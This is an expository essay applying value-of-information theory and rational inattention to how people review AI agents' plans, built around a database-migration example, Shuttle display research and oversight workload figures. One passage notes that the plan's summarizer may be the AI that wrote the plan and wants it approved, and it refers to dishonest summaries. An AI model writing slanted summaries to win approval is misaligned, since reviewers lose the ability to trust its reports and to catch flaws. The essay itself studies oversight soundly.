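# Rational inattention and the value of information in reviewing AI plans

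## Approving a plan without reading all of it

Value of information, from decision theory, and rational inattention, from economics, are related ideas about how much a person should find out before making a choice. Both apply when an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little help, drafts a plan that a person must approve or reject but doesn't have time to read in full. This situation is now common where people work with AI agents.

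A plan here is any proposed course of action, made of parts, that a person (the reviewer) must approve or reject before anyone carries it out. The reviewer's choice is called the verdict. Reading every word of a plan takes back much of the time that delegation was supposed to save. Approving it unread provides no check on its contents, but can be the right policy more often than one might like (see the numbers below).

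### One plan at three lengths

Suppose a company asks an AI system to plan the move of its customer records from an old database to a new one. The system returns a forty-page plan with twelve steps. The plan is to back up the data, build the new tables, copy ten years of records across, run the two databases side by side for a week and then move customer traffic over in stages. A step near the end deletes the old tables. The plan is long because every step includes its commands, the expected output and instructions for undoing it.

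The reviewer might read only a one-line recommendation, such as "approve, low risk, no downtime expected." They might instead read a one-page version with a sentence on each step, a time estimate and a short list of risks, or they might open the full forty pages. A summary is any shorter account of the plan that leaves out some of its detail, including the one-line recommendation.

The plan might have a flaw, such as deleting the old tables in step 11 when the only test of whether the backup restores comes in step 12. If the copied records contain errors and the backup is corrupt, the company has lost those records for good. A careful reader of the full text can catch this from the order of the two commands. Whether a reader of the one-page version can catch it depends on the wording. "Remove old tables and verify backup" is true but gives no clue that the order matters. Someone who reads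 only the one-line recommendation can't catch the flaw.

The reviewer still doesn't always need to read all forty pages. Most of them, such as those on the naming scheme for the new tables, couldn't affect the verdict whatever they contained. A summary needs to keep the few details that could make approval a mistake, and the reviewer usually can't tell from the summary alone whether it does.

### Why planning and approval are separate jobs

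Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues against letting an agent plan and act in one go on large and consequential tasks. If a single agent holds its own goals, makes its plans internally and carries them out, people may never see the plan. Drexler contrasts this with an "open agency", in which different roles handle different stages. Generative models produce several competing plans on request, independent critics help people compare and choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule. The same very capable model could fill several of these roles.

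Drexler thinks the separation is natural for jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, where human organizations already keep planning, decision-making and auditing apart. A single agent may be enough for playing a board game or driving a car. The separation helps with safety because whoever carries out the plan needs a description of it, which a person can also read, at least in principle. Drexler adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection", which makes the planner responsible for explaining the plan clearly.

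This is a good argument for making plans readable, but it leaves open who reads them. If anything, an open agency creates more to read, because each task yields several candidate plans, most of which are discarded. The critics can do part of the comparison, but they give the reviewer a short report on a long plan, and the reviewer must still decide how far to trust that summary. The rule about poor explanations doesn't settle the matter either, because some badly explained plans are sound, and the plan that deletes the tables too early could be very well documented.

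### Attention as the scarce input

OpenAI's tracking of its own researchers provides some of the best figures on how much agent work there is to oversee. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, total agent runtime had been below total human labor. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives a later average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, with more than two thirds of researchers averaging daily peaks of at least four agents at once. At an average of 5.7, a researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking agents would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

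That calculation is crude. Runtime measures activity, and an hour of it doesn't correspond to any fixed number of pages. OpenAI's research staff are also very unlike typical office workers. Still, human attention clearly matters there. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight human hours.

The individual tasks are growing too, although how much is disputed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by the time a human expert needs to complete it. This differs from how long the agent runs, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported from METR's November update that recent models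 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those measured internally at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

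A reviewer has no time to spare whichever side of this disagreement is right. If the benchmark figures carry over to ordinary work, plans cover more tasks and take longer to read. If Naam is right, agents fail more often on messy work, so the reviewer has more errors to catch.

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the general problem in his 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a phrase that Conversable Economist (2015) highlights. Hapgood (2018) reads the essay as shifting concern from the supply of information to the problem of attention. The database plan is a good example of this problem. However easily the AI system produced the forty pages, they take a lot of attention to read, and making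 the plan better or longer does not reduce that.

Simon also thought that people need to allocate attention efficiently, and value-of-information theory and rational inattention are two attempts to work out what that means. In value-of-information theory, the value of reading more of a plan is the expected improvement in the reviewer's verdict, so material that could not change the verdict has no value, however interesting it is. Rational inattention deals with how much to read, and which parts, when all reading takes effort. The reviewer weighs better verdicts against that effort, and the amount of reading is usually measured as mutual information, the expected reduction in the reviewer's uncertainty.

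Rational inattention grew out of work by the economist Christopher Sims in 2003. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the field, opens with Simon's remark. One of its main examples is an employer who has to accept or reject a job applicant of unknown quality and first decides how closely to investigate. The example needs little change to describe someone deciding whether to approve a plan.

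They conjecture that the theory works best for decisions people make over and over with plenty of information available, like a manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day and knows which lines to look at. It fits less well when something new happens quickly. A driver knows where to look for road signs, but probably won't pick out exactly the right facts when the car in front punctures a tire and spins. A reviewer who sees ten database migrations a week is like the manager, but someone reviewing the first plan of its kind may be more like the driver. That seems to limit the theory's use here, because unfamiliar plans are often the ones where a second opinion would be most welcome.

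### The running example

The theory needs a few terms. The *state* is the set of facts about the plan that decide whether approval is right. Real plans can be good or bad in many ways, but two states are enough to start with: the plan is sound, or it is fatally flawed. The reviewer doesn't know which. The *payoff* is what the reviewer (or the reviewer's employer) gains or loses from a verdict in a given state. Here are the payoffs for the database plan, in arbitrary units:

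| Verdict | Plan is sound | Plan is fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | +10 | −100 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 |

Losing the customer database would do ten times as much harm as a successful migration would do good. Rejecting the plan is assigned a value of zero because it leaves the company where it was. This simplifies the arithmetic, but the true value of rejecting a sound plan is usually below zero because it causes delay and rework.

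The *prior* is the set of probabilities the reviewer assigns to the states before reading. In a made-up example, the reviewer might assign a 5% probability to the plan being fatally flawed because 10 of the last 200 plans like it were. OpenAI's agents fail at far more than 5% of delegated tasks, but failing to finish a task is different from proposing a plan that would wreck a database.

With this prior, approving the plan unread has an expected payoff of

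0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

Rejecting the plan yields 0, so a reviewer who can read none of it should approve. Approval remains the better choice as long as the chance of a fatal flaw is below one in eleven. This follows from the payoffs, though some readers will find it uncomfortable because one approval in twenty ends in disaster. Readers who think a lost database is worse than −100 can change that value in the table.

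A *signal* is anything the reviewer observes that is more likely in one state than in another. It could be a sentence in the summary, a failed automated test or a colleague's doubtful look. The *posterior* is the probability the reviewer assigns to each state after seeing the signal, calculated with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the reviewer reads the one-page summary and finds no mention of a tested backup. Among flawed plans, 80% have a summary with this gap. Among sound plans 10% have it as well, because the test was in the plan and simply didn't make it onto the page. Then

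P(flawed | gap) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30.

Out of a thousand plans, 50 would be flawed, and 40 of those would have the gap. Of the 950 sound plans, 95 would also have it. So 135 plans would have the gap, and about 30% of them (40) would be flawed.

The signal has raised the probability of a fatal flaw from 5% to about 30%. The expected payoff of approving is now about −22.6, so the reviewer should reject the plan, even though about 70% of plans with this gap have no fatal flaw. If the summary had mentioned a tested backup, the probability of a flaw would have dropped to about 1.2%, and the expected payoff of approving would have risen to about 8.7. The reviewer can therefore decide based on whether one page contains that sentence, with at least 39 pages still unread.

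The table leaves out the time and attention that reading takes. *Decision quality* is the verdict's expected payoff before subtracting the value of that time and attention, and *net value* is what remains afterward. A reviewer who reads all forty pages of every plan will have excellent decision quality but may still have lower net value than a colleague who reads one page of each.

Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that their theory allows people's priors to be wrong, and that a wrong prior distorts what people choose to pay attention to as well as what they conclude. A reviewer who wrongly believes that only one plan in a thousand is flawed will approve the plan despite the gap in the summary, because the posterior is still below 1%. Worse, that reviewer will see little reason to open the summary at all.

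The analysis so far describes how a reviewer should read, given numbers that real reviewers seldom have. Mathematical models extend it to plans with many parts, summaries that guide later reading, and planners who want approval, but their results are only as good as their assumptions about payoffs and the effort of reading. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way. Researchers fix the prior and the payoffs and watch what people choose to look at, though the task is often as simple as judging colored balls on a screen. Simulations and working systems are closer to the real job, because researchers can use them to run many tasks through a review policy and count the mistakes. Researchers can also interview people who oversee agents and study the records that reviewers leave at work. Those records can contain the verdict and the minutes spent on it, but someone still has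 to establish separately whether the plan was sound.

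## When more detail cannot change the verdict

The one-in-eleven limit in the database example comes from comparing the two verdicts. If p is the chance of a fatal flaw, approving has an expected payoff of

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

Rejecting has a value of 0, so approving and rejecting are equally good when p = 10/110, or about 9.1%. In general, if a sound plan gains G and a flawed one loses L, the approval threshold is G/(G + L). This depends only on the ratio of L to G, so a reviewer who can't put a figure on either can still estimate the threshold if they are fairly sure that losing the database would be about ten times as bad as finishing the migration would be good.

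Reading more of the plan can improve the verdict only if it might move the reviewer's probability across the 9.1% threshold.

### What a check is worth

If a colleague could always tell the reviewer whether a plan has a fatal flaw, the reviewer would approve the 95% of plans that are sound and reject the rest, for an average payoff of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Without that help, the reviewer approves everything and averages 4.5. The difference, 5.0, is the expected value of perfect information, an idea that goes back to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Learning about the flaw can't be worth more than this on average, so reading all forty pages to look for it isn't justified if that takes more than 5.0 units of time and effort.

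Real checks miss some flaws. Suppose an automated test catches 60% of fatal flaws and never raises a false alarm. If 50 of a thousand plans have a fatal flaw, the test catches 30 of them and the reviewer approves the other 970 plans, including 20 flawed ones. The average payoff is 9.5 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.5, so the test is worth 3.0. This is the expected value of imperfect information, which textbooks also call the value of sample information.

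The one-page summary has a gap about the backup in 80% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones. For every thousand plans, a reviewer who rejects all those with the gap avoids 40 disasters but also rejects 95 sound migrations. The average payoff is 7.55, so the summary is worth 3.05, almost the same as the test.

These values depend heavily on the reviewer's initial estimate of p. Below the threshold, perfect information is worth 100p because it prevents disasters the reviewer would have approved. Above the threshold, it is worth 10(1 − p) because it lets the reviewer approve sound plans they would have rejected. The value peaks at about 9.1 units, at the threshold.

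### When a summary is enough

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove exactly when information is worth nothing. For a reviewer who has just finished a summary, the omitted detail is worth nothing if and only if some verdict that is best now would still be best at every posterior the detail could produce. Otherwise the detail has positive value even if it is unlikely to change the verdict, but that value may be too small to justify reading it. The condition covers all the omitted detail together, since two facts can matter jointly when neither matters alone.

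With two verdicts and two states, the condition is easy to check using odds. A summary that mentions a tested backup leaves the chance of a flaw at about 1.2%, or odds of 1 to 85.5. The threshold is 1 to 10, so a further detail can change the verdict only if it is more than 8.55 times as likely in a flawed plan as in a sound one. For a reviewer who has read nothing, the odds are 1 to 19, and a detail more than 1.9 times as likely in a flawed plan is enough.

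Suppose someone offers the reassured reviewer a second one-page summary, independent of the first and equally reliable. A gap in it would be eight times as likely if the plan were flawed as if it were sound. Finding one would raise the probability of disaster sevenfold, from 1.2% to 8.6%, but that is still just below the 9.1% needed to change the verdict, so the second summary is worth nothing to this reviewer.

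Important facts can be worthless in the same sense. Say page 23 shows that the migration will run far over budget, which cuts the gain from a sound plan from 10 to 4. The company would care about that, but at a 1.2% chance of a fatal flaw, approving would still have an expected payoff of about 2.8, so the reviewer approves with or without page 23. A reviewer who had skipped the summary and was still at 5% would reject the plan after reading page 23, because the expected payoff of approving would fall to 0.95 × 4 − 5 = −1.2. Whether a summary can safely omit the overrun therefore depends on what its reader already believes, which makes it hard to write one summary for everybody.

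The order of the two commands in steps 11 and 12 determines whether the plan has the fatal flaw. A reassured reviewer who checks them will find nothing wrong about 86 times in 87. Checking is still worth about 1.2 units (1.2% of 100), because finding the flaw prevents such a large loss. This reviewer should therefore read the two commands instead of the budget page, even though the commands are almost certainly fine and the budget page probably contains bad news.

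De Lara and Gossner also show how much a small piece of news is worth. In their main illustration, a person decides whether to insure a valuable object and for how much. If the person thinks a loss unlikely enough to go uninsured, slightly worse news doesn't change that decision and has no value. The same news is most valuable to someone indifferent between insuring and not insuring, and its value then grows in proportion to how far it shifts the person's belief. Someone who already buys insurance can adjust the amount a little, so the news has some value, but that value grows with the square of the shift and is therefore very small when the shift is small.

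The database reviewer, like the person deciding whether to insure at all, faces a yes-or-no choice. News that is equally likely to raise or lower the estimated chance of a flaw by one percentage point is worth 0.55 units when the estimate starts at 9.1%, and nothing when it starts at 5%. If the reviewer could instead choose any share of the traffic to move first, the same news could be worth a little even at 5%.

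### Comparing two reports when the payoffs are unknown

Someone designing a standard summary for many reviewers won't know all their payoffs and priors, so it would help to know whether one kind of report is better than another for every reviewer. The statistician David Blackwell identified the conditions under which this is true.

In Blackwell's framework, a report is a table of the probability of each message in each state. One report is a *garbling* of another if someone who sees only the second report's message could produce the first by altering that message at random. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes this as PM = Q, where P is the table for the original report, Q is the table for the garbled one, and M gives the chance of turning each message of P into each message of Q. Blackwell's theorem is that P is at least as good as Q for every prior and every set of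 payoffs exactly when such an M exists.

For example, an assistant might read the one-page summary and pass on only half of the gaps, chosen by coin toss. This report is a garbling of the page, so no reviewer could do better with it than with the page. In the running example, the report is worth about 1.5, half as much as the page.

A summary written purely from the plan is likewise a garbling of the plan, so the full text is at least as good for a reader who has unlimited time and misses nothing. The theorem leaves out the attention that reading takes, which the next section measures with entropy, and the mistakes a tired reader makes late in a long plan. Even for a perfect reader, a summary can be more useful than the full text if its author adds something that isn't in the plan, such as what happened when they tried restoring the backup.

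Many pairs of reports have no such ranking. The automated test and the one-page summary are one of them, since the test has no false alarms and the page catches more flaws. Which is better depends on the payoffs, here with the chance of a flaw held at 5%:

| Gain if sound, loss if flawed | Value of the one-page summary | Value of the automated test |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 100 | 3.05 | 3.0 |
| 20, 100 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
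| 10, 200 | 6.55 | 5.5 |

The page misses fewer disasters than the test but raises more false alarms about migrations that would have succeeded, so the page is better when disasters are worse and the test is better when successful migrations are worth more.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbled version of a report is never better than the original. He could prove the converse, that a report which is never better than another must be a garbled version of it, only for problems with two states. Other mathematicians extended the converse to reports with a finite number of possible messages, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. The later paper also compares reports using only decisions with a limited number of options. With two states, a report that is at least as good as another for every approve-or-reject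 choice is also at least as good for every choice with more options. With more than two states, a report could pass the approve-or-reject comparison and still do worse once the reviewer has a third option.

### Amending the plan, or learning from it

Real reviewers can often send a plan back with changes, as well as approve or reject it. Suppose the reviewer learns from an accurate summary that the plan has a fatal flaw, but not where the flaw is. That is enough to choose between approving and rejecting. Now suppose the reviewer can also amend the plan, and the flaw is equally likely to be in the deletion step or the copying step. Fixing the right step has a payoff of 6 after accounting for rework, while fixing the wrong one still loses the database, for a payoff of −100. Guessing has an expected payoff of (6 − 100)/2 = −47, so a reviewer with only the summary must still reject. Learning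 where the flaw is would be worth 6 units, so the summary is no longer sufficient.

Adding an option can make detail less valuable. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives the example of a doctor treating an injured hand, which may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture. The doctor can do nothing or put the hand in a cast. Adding surgery as an option does not lower the value of any information, whatever the doctor believes beforehand. Adding a mild course of exercises can lower it, because the exercises are a tolerable choice across a wide range of uncertain beliefs, and a doctor who can fall back on them has less reason to find out more.

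Whitmeyer proves that adding a single option makes information more valuable in every case exactly when the option is "refining", meaning that it is the best choice for some beliefs, all of which previously favoured the same existing option. An amendment that is worth choosing only when the reviewer is fairly sure where the flaw lies can meet this condition, because it replaces some rejections and no approvals. A cautious compromise usually doesn't, because it replaces some of both. Suppose the reviewer can also approve the migration but postpone all deletions for a month, with a payoff of 6 if the plan is sound and −10 if it is flawed. This is the best choice whenever the chance of a flaw is between about 4.3% and 37.5%. At 5%, it makes the reviewer better off but leaves less to gain from reading, since the value of perfect information falls from 5.0 to 4.3.

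Reading a plan is less useful when the reviewer has fewer verdicts to choose from. If a manager has made it clear that the reviewer can't reject the plan, approval is the only verdict left, and reading the plan can't lead to a better one.

Reviewers may also need to use what they learn from a plan in other decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) shows that every kind of information is worth at least as much in decision problem A as in problem B exactly when A amounts to B plus a separate decision, with the payoffs added together. The overrun on page 23 was worth nothing to the reassured reviewer's verdict, but suppose the reviewer must also decide whether to set money aside. Doing so gains 2 if there is an overrun and loses 1 if there isn't, and three plans in ten overrun. Without page 23, the reviewer shouldn't set money aside, because the expected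 payoff is −0.1. With it, the reviewer sets money aside only when there is an overrun, and gains 0.6 on average.

Whitmeyer notes that repeating a decision has a similar effect. If the company uses one template for ten migrations, and the flaw is in all of them or none, perfect information is worth 50 instead of 5. A summary that is good enough for approving one migration may therefore be a poor basis for approving the template.

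### Deciding what to show at Mission Control

*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) presents a rule, based on the value of information, for choosing what to show flight engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. During an engine firing, or burn, an engineer who sees a fault may have to choose quickly between continuing, stopping and redirecting fuel. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping early could leave it short of the speed it needs. The screens were so crowded with pressures, temperatures and valve positions that the relevant numbers were easy to miss.

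The computer already has all the sensor data, so displaying more costs it almost nothing. The cost falls on the engineer, who needs time to read it. Horvitz and Barry therefore define the *expected value of revealed information* (EVRI). Let **E** be all the data the computer holds, E the part already on the screen and e a possible addition. A*(E) is the action that an expert would choose after seeing only E. The computer then works out how good that action is using everything it knows:

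eu[A*(E)] = Σⱼ u(A*(E), Hⱼ) · p(Hⱼ | **E**),

where the Hⱼ are the possible states of the engine and u is the payoff. The value of revealing e is

EVRI = eu[A*(E + e)] − eu[A*(E)].

The EVRI is zero if the extra data leaves the action unchanged. In the database example, suppose a program has read the whole plan and detected that the deletion comes too early. The reviewer has seen a reassuring summary and is about to approve. Showing them the two commands reduces the loss from 100 to 0, so the EVRI is 100. If the order of the commands is fine, the reviewer approves anyway and the EVRI is 0. The first case has a 1.2% chance, so the average EVRI is 1.2 units, the same value found earlier for looking up the commands.

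EVRI can also be negative, unlike the ordinary value of information. Suppose the plan is sound and tests the backup on page 31, but the one-page summary doesn't mention the test. If a reviewer would have approved the plan without reading it, showing them the summary leads them to reject a good plan, and the EVRI is −10.

A second measure, the *net* expected value of revealed information (NEVRI), includes delay. Payoffs depend on when the action happens, and the computer compares acting after reading E and e with acting sooner on E alone. Suppose the two commands take four minutes to find and understand, and each minute reduces the gain from a sound migration by 0.5. A reassured reviewer who always looks them up avoids an average loss of 1.2 but loses nearly 2.0 to delay, so it would be better not to look. A program that has already read the plan can do better by interrupting only when the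 order is wrong, which saves the reviewer the four minutes in all other cases.

Both measures assume an expert who draws the right conclusion from whatever is on the screen. For everyone else there is the *expected value of displayed information* (EVDI), which replaces the expert's choice with the probability of each action that this particular reader might take:

EVDI = Σᵢ p(Aᵢ | E, e) · Σⱼ u[Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(E + e)] · p(Hⱼ | **E**) − Σᵢ p(Aᵢ | E) · Σⱼ u[Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(E)] · p(Hⱼ | **E**).

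Here t is the time the reader needs. If a new reviewer sees the two commands but recognizes the danger only 40% of the time, then showing them is worth 40 instead of 100, before accounting for any delay. To estimate such probabilities, Horvitz and Barry asked trainers of flight engineers to take the expert model of the engine and delete the distinctions that a trainee wouldn't yet know. The trainers found this fairly natural. Predicting a trainee's actions from the trainee's beliefs was harder, since trainees may not choose the action that is best even given what they believe and want.

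In principle, the best display is the set of data with the highest net value, but there are too many sets to try them all. Just forty pages allow over a trillion selections. Horvitz and Barry suggest testing one item or cluster at a time, which is fast but can miss facts that matter only in combination. They also suggest ignoring reading time and finding the smallest set of data that leads to the same action as the full set.

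Only some of this reached working flight engineers. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, by Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, describes the project, Vista, as a collaboration between NASA and two parts of the aerospace company Rockwell. Vista-I was a laboratory prototype in which each engine system had a compact panel that expanded in place into a detailed one when a problem seemed likely. Vista-II read live data from the Shuttle, and Horvitz and Barry say it went into service at Mission Control in 1993. *Vista Goes Online*, by Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, describes it as still awaiting certification, presumably because the paper was written earlier.

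Vista-II switched from a short list of fault groups to a full list of faults when the probability of any fault passed a level that the engineer could set with a slider. It also ranked four possible responses by expected payoff, and engineers could override its choice of display. A probability threshold is a simpler rule than EVRI. It would expand the display for a likely fault that doesn't affect what to do, and could leave it compact for a 1% chance of an explosion. EVRI was running only in a prototype of the next version, Vista-III, where it highlighted important readings in color. Using it to expand panels was still under study. EVDI's inventors thought it was more promising for training than for live operations, where experts made the decisions.

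Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic. That is encouraging, but comparing the engineers' decisions with and without the new displays would have provided stronger evidence.

### Who works out what is worth reading

EVRI is hard to use in practice for reviewing plans, because only someone who has already read the detail can calculate the value of revealing it. The reviewer wants to avoid reading forty pages, and would have to read them to do the calculation.

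One way around this is to estimate the value in advance from past plans, as with the 80% and 10% figures for the missing backup test. To get such figures, somebody has to read a fair number of plans in full and find out which were flawed. The figures are averages for a kind of plan, so a reviewer can use them to decide whether to open the commands for database migrations in general, but not to tell whether a particular migration has its commands in the wrong order.

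The alternative is to trust whoever has read the plan to pass on anything that could change the verdict. At Mission Control, the reader was a program that had a tested model of the engine and no stake in the answer. When an AI system proposes a plan, the reader may be the system that wrote it and is trying to get it approved. A later section covers dishonest summaries.

Even an honest summarizer can leave out a detail that matters if it misjudges the reviewer's payoffs. Suppose it estimates the loss from a lost database at 20 when it is actually 100. It would then expect the reviewer to approve any plan with less than a one-in-three chance of a flaw. A missing backup test raises that chance to 30%, which would not seem to change the verdict, so the summarizer omits it to save the reviewer's time. The reviewer then approves a plan with an expected payoff of −22.6 and cannot tell from the summary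 that anything is wrong. A summarizer therefore needs to know roughly where the reviewer's threshold is, or else include any detail that could bring the chance of a flaw near it.

### When the prior or the list of states is wrong

Too much trust in a prior does more harm than too much suspicion. The overconfident reviewer described earlier, who puts the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand, values perfect information at 0.1 when it is really worth 5.0. A reviewer who wrongly believes that one plan in five is flawed would reject every plan if none could be read, but values perfect information at 8 and so has a strong reason to read. After reading the one-page summary, this reviewer approves plans without the gap and rejects those with it, as a reviewer with the right prior would. Too much suspicion therefore mainly wastes reading time, provided the reviewer does read.

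A short record of success isn't much protection against overconfidence. If the true rate of fatal flaws were right at the 9.1% threshold, thirty plans in a row would still all be sound about 6% of the time.

Errors in the list of states are harder to deal with. Barry and colleagues could say that the Shuttle engine's possible faults and the valid responses to them were known in advance, but a database plan comes with no such list. Suppose that 2% of plans copy customer records through a server in a country where the company may not legally store them, causing a loss of 100, and the reviewer has never thought of this. The server's location is equally common in plans the reviewer would call sound and plans they would call flawed, so the calculation puts the value of checking it at zero, when the true value is about 2.0.

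Horvitz and Barry were aware of the general problem and wanted future systems to judge how far to trust their own diagnoses and to recognize when a person was likely to understand the situation better. A reader commenting on *Value of information: four examples*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a comparison with SHRDLU, an early AI program that did well in a small, simple domain where people could write rules for everything. Similar programs proved nearly useless in larger domains.

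A reviewer who fully trusts the list of states has no reason to read a few pages at random. But reading random pages is one of the few ways a reviewer might come across the server and learn that the list was too short.

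## How closely to read when reading is costly

The reports compared so far were fixed in advance, such as a test that misses 40% of fatal flaws or a page with a known chance of a gap. A reviewer with all forty pages open can choose whether to skim the plan, search it for "delete", read step 11 twice or ask a colleague one pointed question. Rational inattention treats all of these as a single choice. The reviewer picks any signal about the state, spends effort in proportion to the uncertainty it removes, and then gives the verdict that is better given that signal.

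### Measuring how much the reviewer reads

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on communication. If the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit. A database plan with a 5% chance of a fatal flaw is much less uncertain than a coin toss:

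H = −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.150 + 0.049 = 0.199 nats.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a signal reduces entropy. The one-page summary has a gap about the backup 13.5% of the time. A gap raises the chance of a flaw to about 30% and the entropy to 0.608, so the reviewer is less sure than before. The other 86.5% of the time, the chance of a flaw falls to 1.2% and the entropy to 0.063. The average entropy after reading is 0.135 × 0.608 + 0.865 × 0.063 ≈ 0.137, so the page reduces entropy by about 0.062 nats, a little under a third of the original uncertainty.

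The attention cost λ converts nats into payoff units. Reading the page improves the verdict by 3.05 units. At λ = 20, reading it costs about 1.24 units, so it is well worth reading. At λ = 50, it costs about 3.10 units, slightly more than the gain, so the reviewer should skip it.

### Choosing a signal and then a verdict

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) solves this problem for any choice among a finite number of options. The reviewer knows the prior and λ, and decides how likely each signal should be in each state. They then see the signal, update their beliefs and choose an option. The best strategy maximizes the expected value of the choice minus the cost of reading, which is λ times the mutual information between the state and the signal.

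A reviewer choosing between two verdicts never needs a signal with more than two values. Suppose a signal can be "excellent", "acceptable" or "dangerous", and the reviewer approves after either of the first two. Merging "excellent" and "acceptable" into "fine" changes no verdict, and the merged signal takes less attention because it removes less uncertainty. The reviewer should stop once they know which verdict the plan merits, because learning how good a sound plan is wastes attention unless they can also amend the plan or use the knowledge in another decision. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition*, point out that two values are enough under any cost function that never assigns a lower cost to a more informative signal.

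With an entropy cost, the best signal also leads to a simple formula for the verdict. Let V be the payoff from approving in a given state, with rejection worth 0, and let P be the share of all plans that the reviewer approves. Then

P(approve | state) = P·e^(V/λ) / (P·e^(V/λ) + 1 − P).

This is a version of the logit model, which economists have long used to describe choices that vary from one occasion to the next. The share P isn't a free parameter. It is the value that maximizes the average of λ ln(P·e^(V/λ) + 1 − P) over the states. For a plan that gains G if sound and loses L if flawed, with a chance p of a flaw, the solution is

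P = (1 − p)/(1 − e^(−L/λ)) − p/(e^(G/λ) − 1),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the result falls outside that range.

For the database plan at λ = 20, P is about 0.88. The reviewer rejects about 12% of plans, passes about 4.7% of the flawed ones and refuses about 7.7% of the sound ones. Roughly three in five rejected plans are sound, which sounds bad until one remembers that a lost database costs ten times as much as a missed migration. Here is how that strategy compares with some others at the same λ:

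| What the reviewer does | Decision quality | Reading cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every plan unread | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 |
| Reads the one-page summary | 7.55 | 1.24 | 6.31 |
| Finds out for certain | 9.50 | 3.97 | 5.53 |
| Uses the best signal | 8.54 | 2.03 | 6.51 |

The one-page summary comes close to the best signal, even though its author knew nothing about rational inattention. A reviewer who is certain gives the best verdicts, but gaining the last few percent of accuracy takes more attention than it is worth.

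### Which plans get the wrong verdict

Real plans range from excellent to ruinous, with many in between. The hiring example from Maćkowiak and colleagues shows what the theory predicts in that case. Hiring an applicant of quality x is worth x, and turning them away is worth a known amount R. If the employer initially thinks x is as likely to exceed R by any given amount as to fall short by it, the formula becomes

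P(hire | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − R)/λ)).

An applicant exactly at R has an even chance of being accepted. The employer wrongly rejects 27% of applicants who are better than R by one λ, under 5% of those who are better by three λ, and fewer than 1% of those who are better by five. Wrongful acceptances of applicants worse than R follow the same pattern. Mistakes are therefore most common among applicants close to R, where they do little harm, and rare among excellent or terrible ones.

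When the employer starts out leaning one way, the formula includes a bias term, and the employer chooses as if hiring any applicant, good or bad, were worth an extra λ ln(P/(1 − P)). For the database reviewer at λ = 20, that bias is about 40 units in favor of approval. Without it, the reviewer would refuse 38% of sound plans, because the gain of 10 from approving one is only half of λ. The bias cuts that to 7.7%, but raises the share of flawed plans approved from 0.7% to 4.7%.

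The bias toward approval depends on who wrote the plan. If a second planner's work is flawed 10% of the time, the bias is only about 22 units, and the same reviewer refuses nearly 17% of that planner's sound plans, more than twice the rate for the first planner. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe this effect as a source of discrimination in hiring. An employer who expects less of a group looks at its members differently, so good applicants from that group are hurt by both the lower expectation and the kind of attention they get.

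### When to give a verdict without reading

Sometimes the best strategy is to read nothing. In *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) give conditions that identify exactly when this happens. They argue more generally that a rationally inattentive person often considers only some of the available options, and a reviewer who considers only approval has no reason to read the plan.

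Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, gives the condition in a convenient form. A strategy that follows the logit formula is optimal exactly when every option a, including any that the person never picks, satisfies

E[ e^(u(a)/λ) / Σ_b P(b)·e^(u(b)/λ) ] ≤ 1,

where u(a) is the option's payoff in each state, P(b) is the overall probability of picking option b, and E is the average over states. If the reviewer always approves, the denominator is e^(V/λ). Rejection has a payoff of 0, so its numerator is 1. Approving unread is therefore optimal if

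E[e^(−V/λ)] ≤ 1.

If the reviewer always rejects, the denominator is 1, and the condition for approval becomes

E[e^(V/λ)] ≤ 1.

If neither inequality holds, the reviewer should read something.

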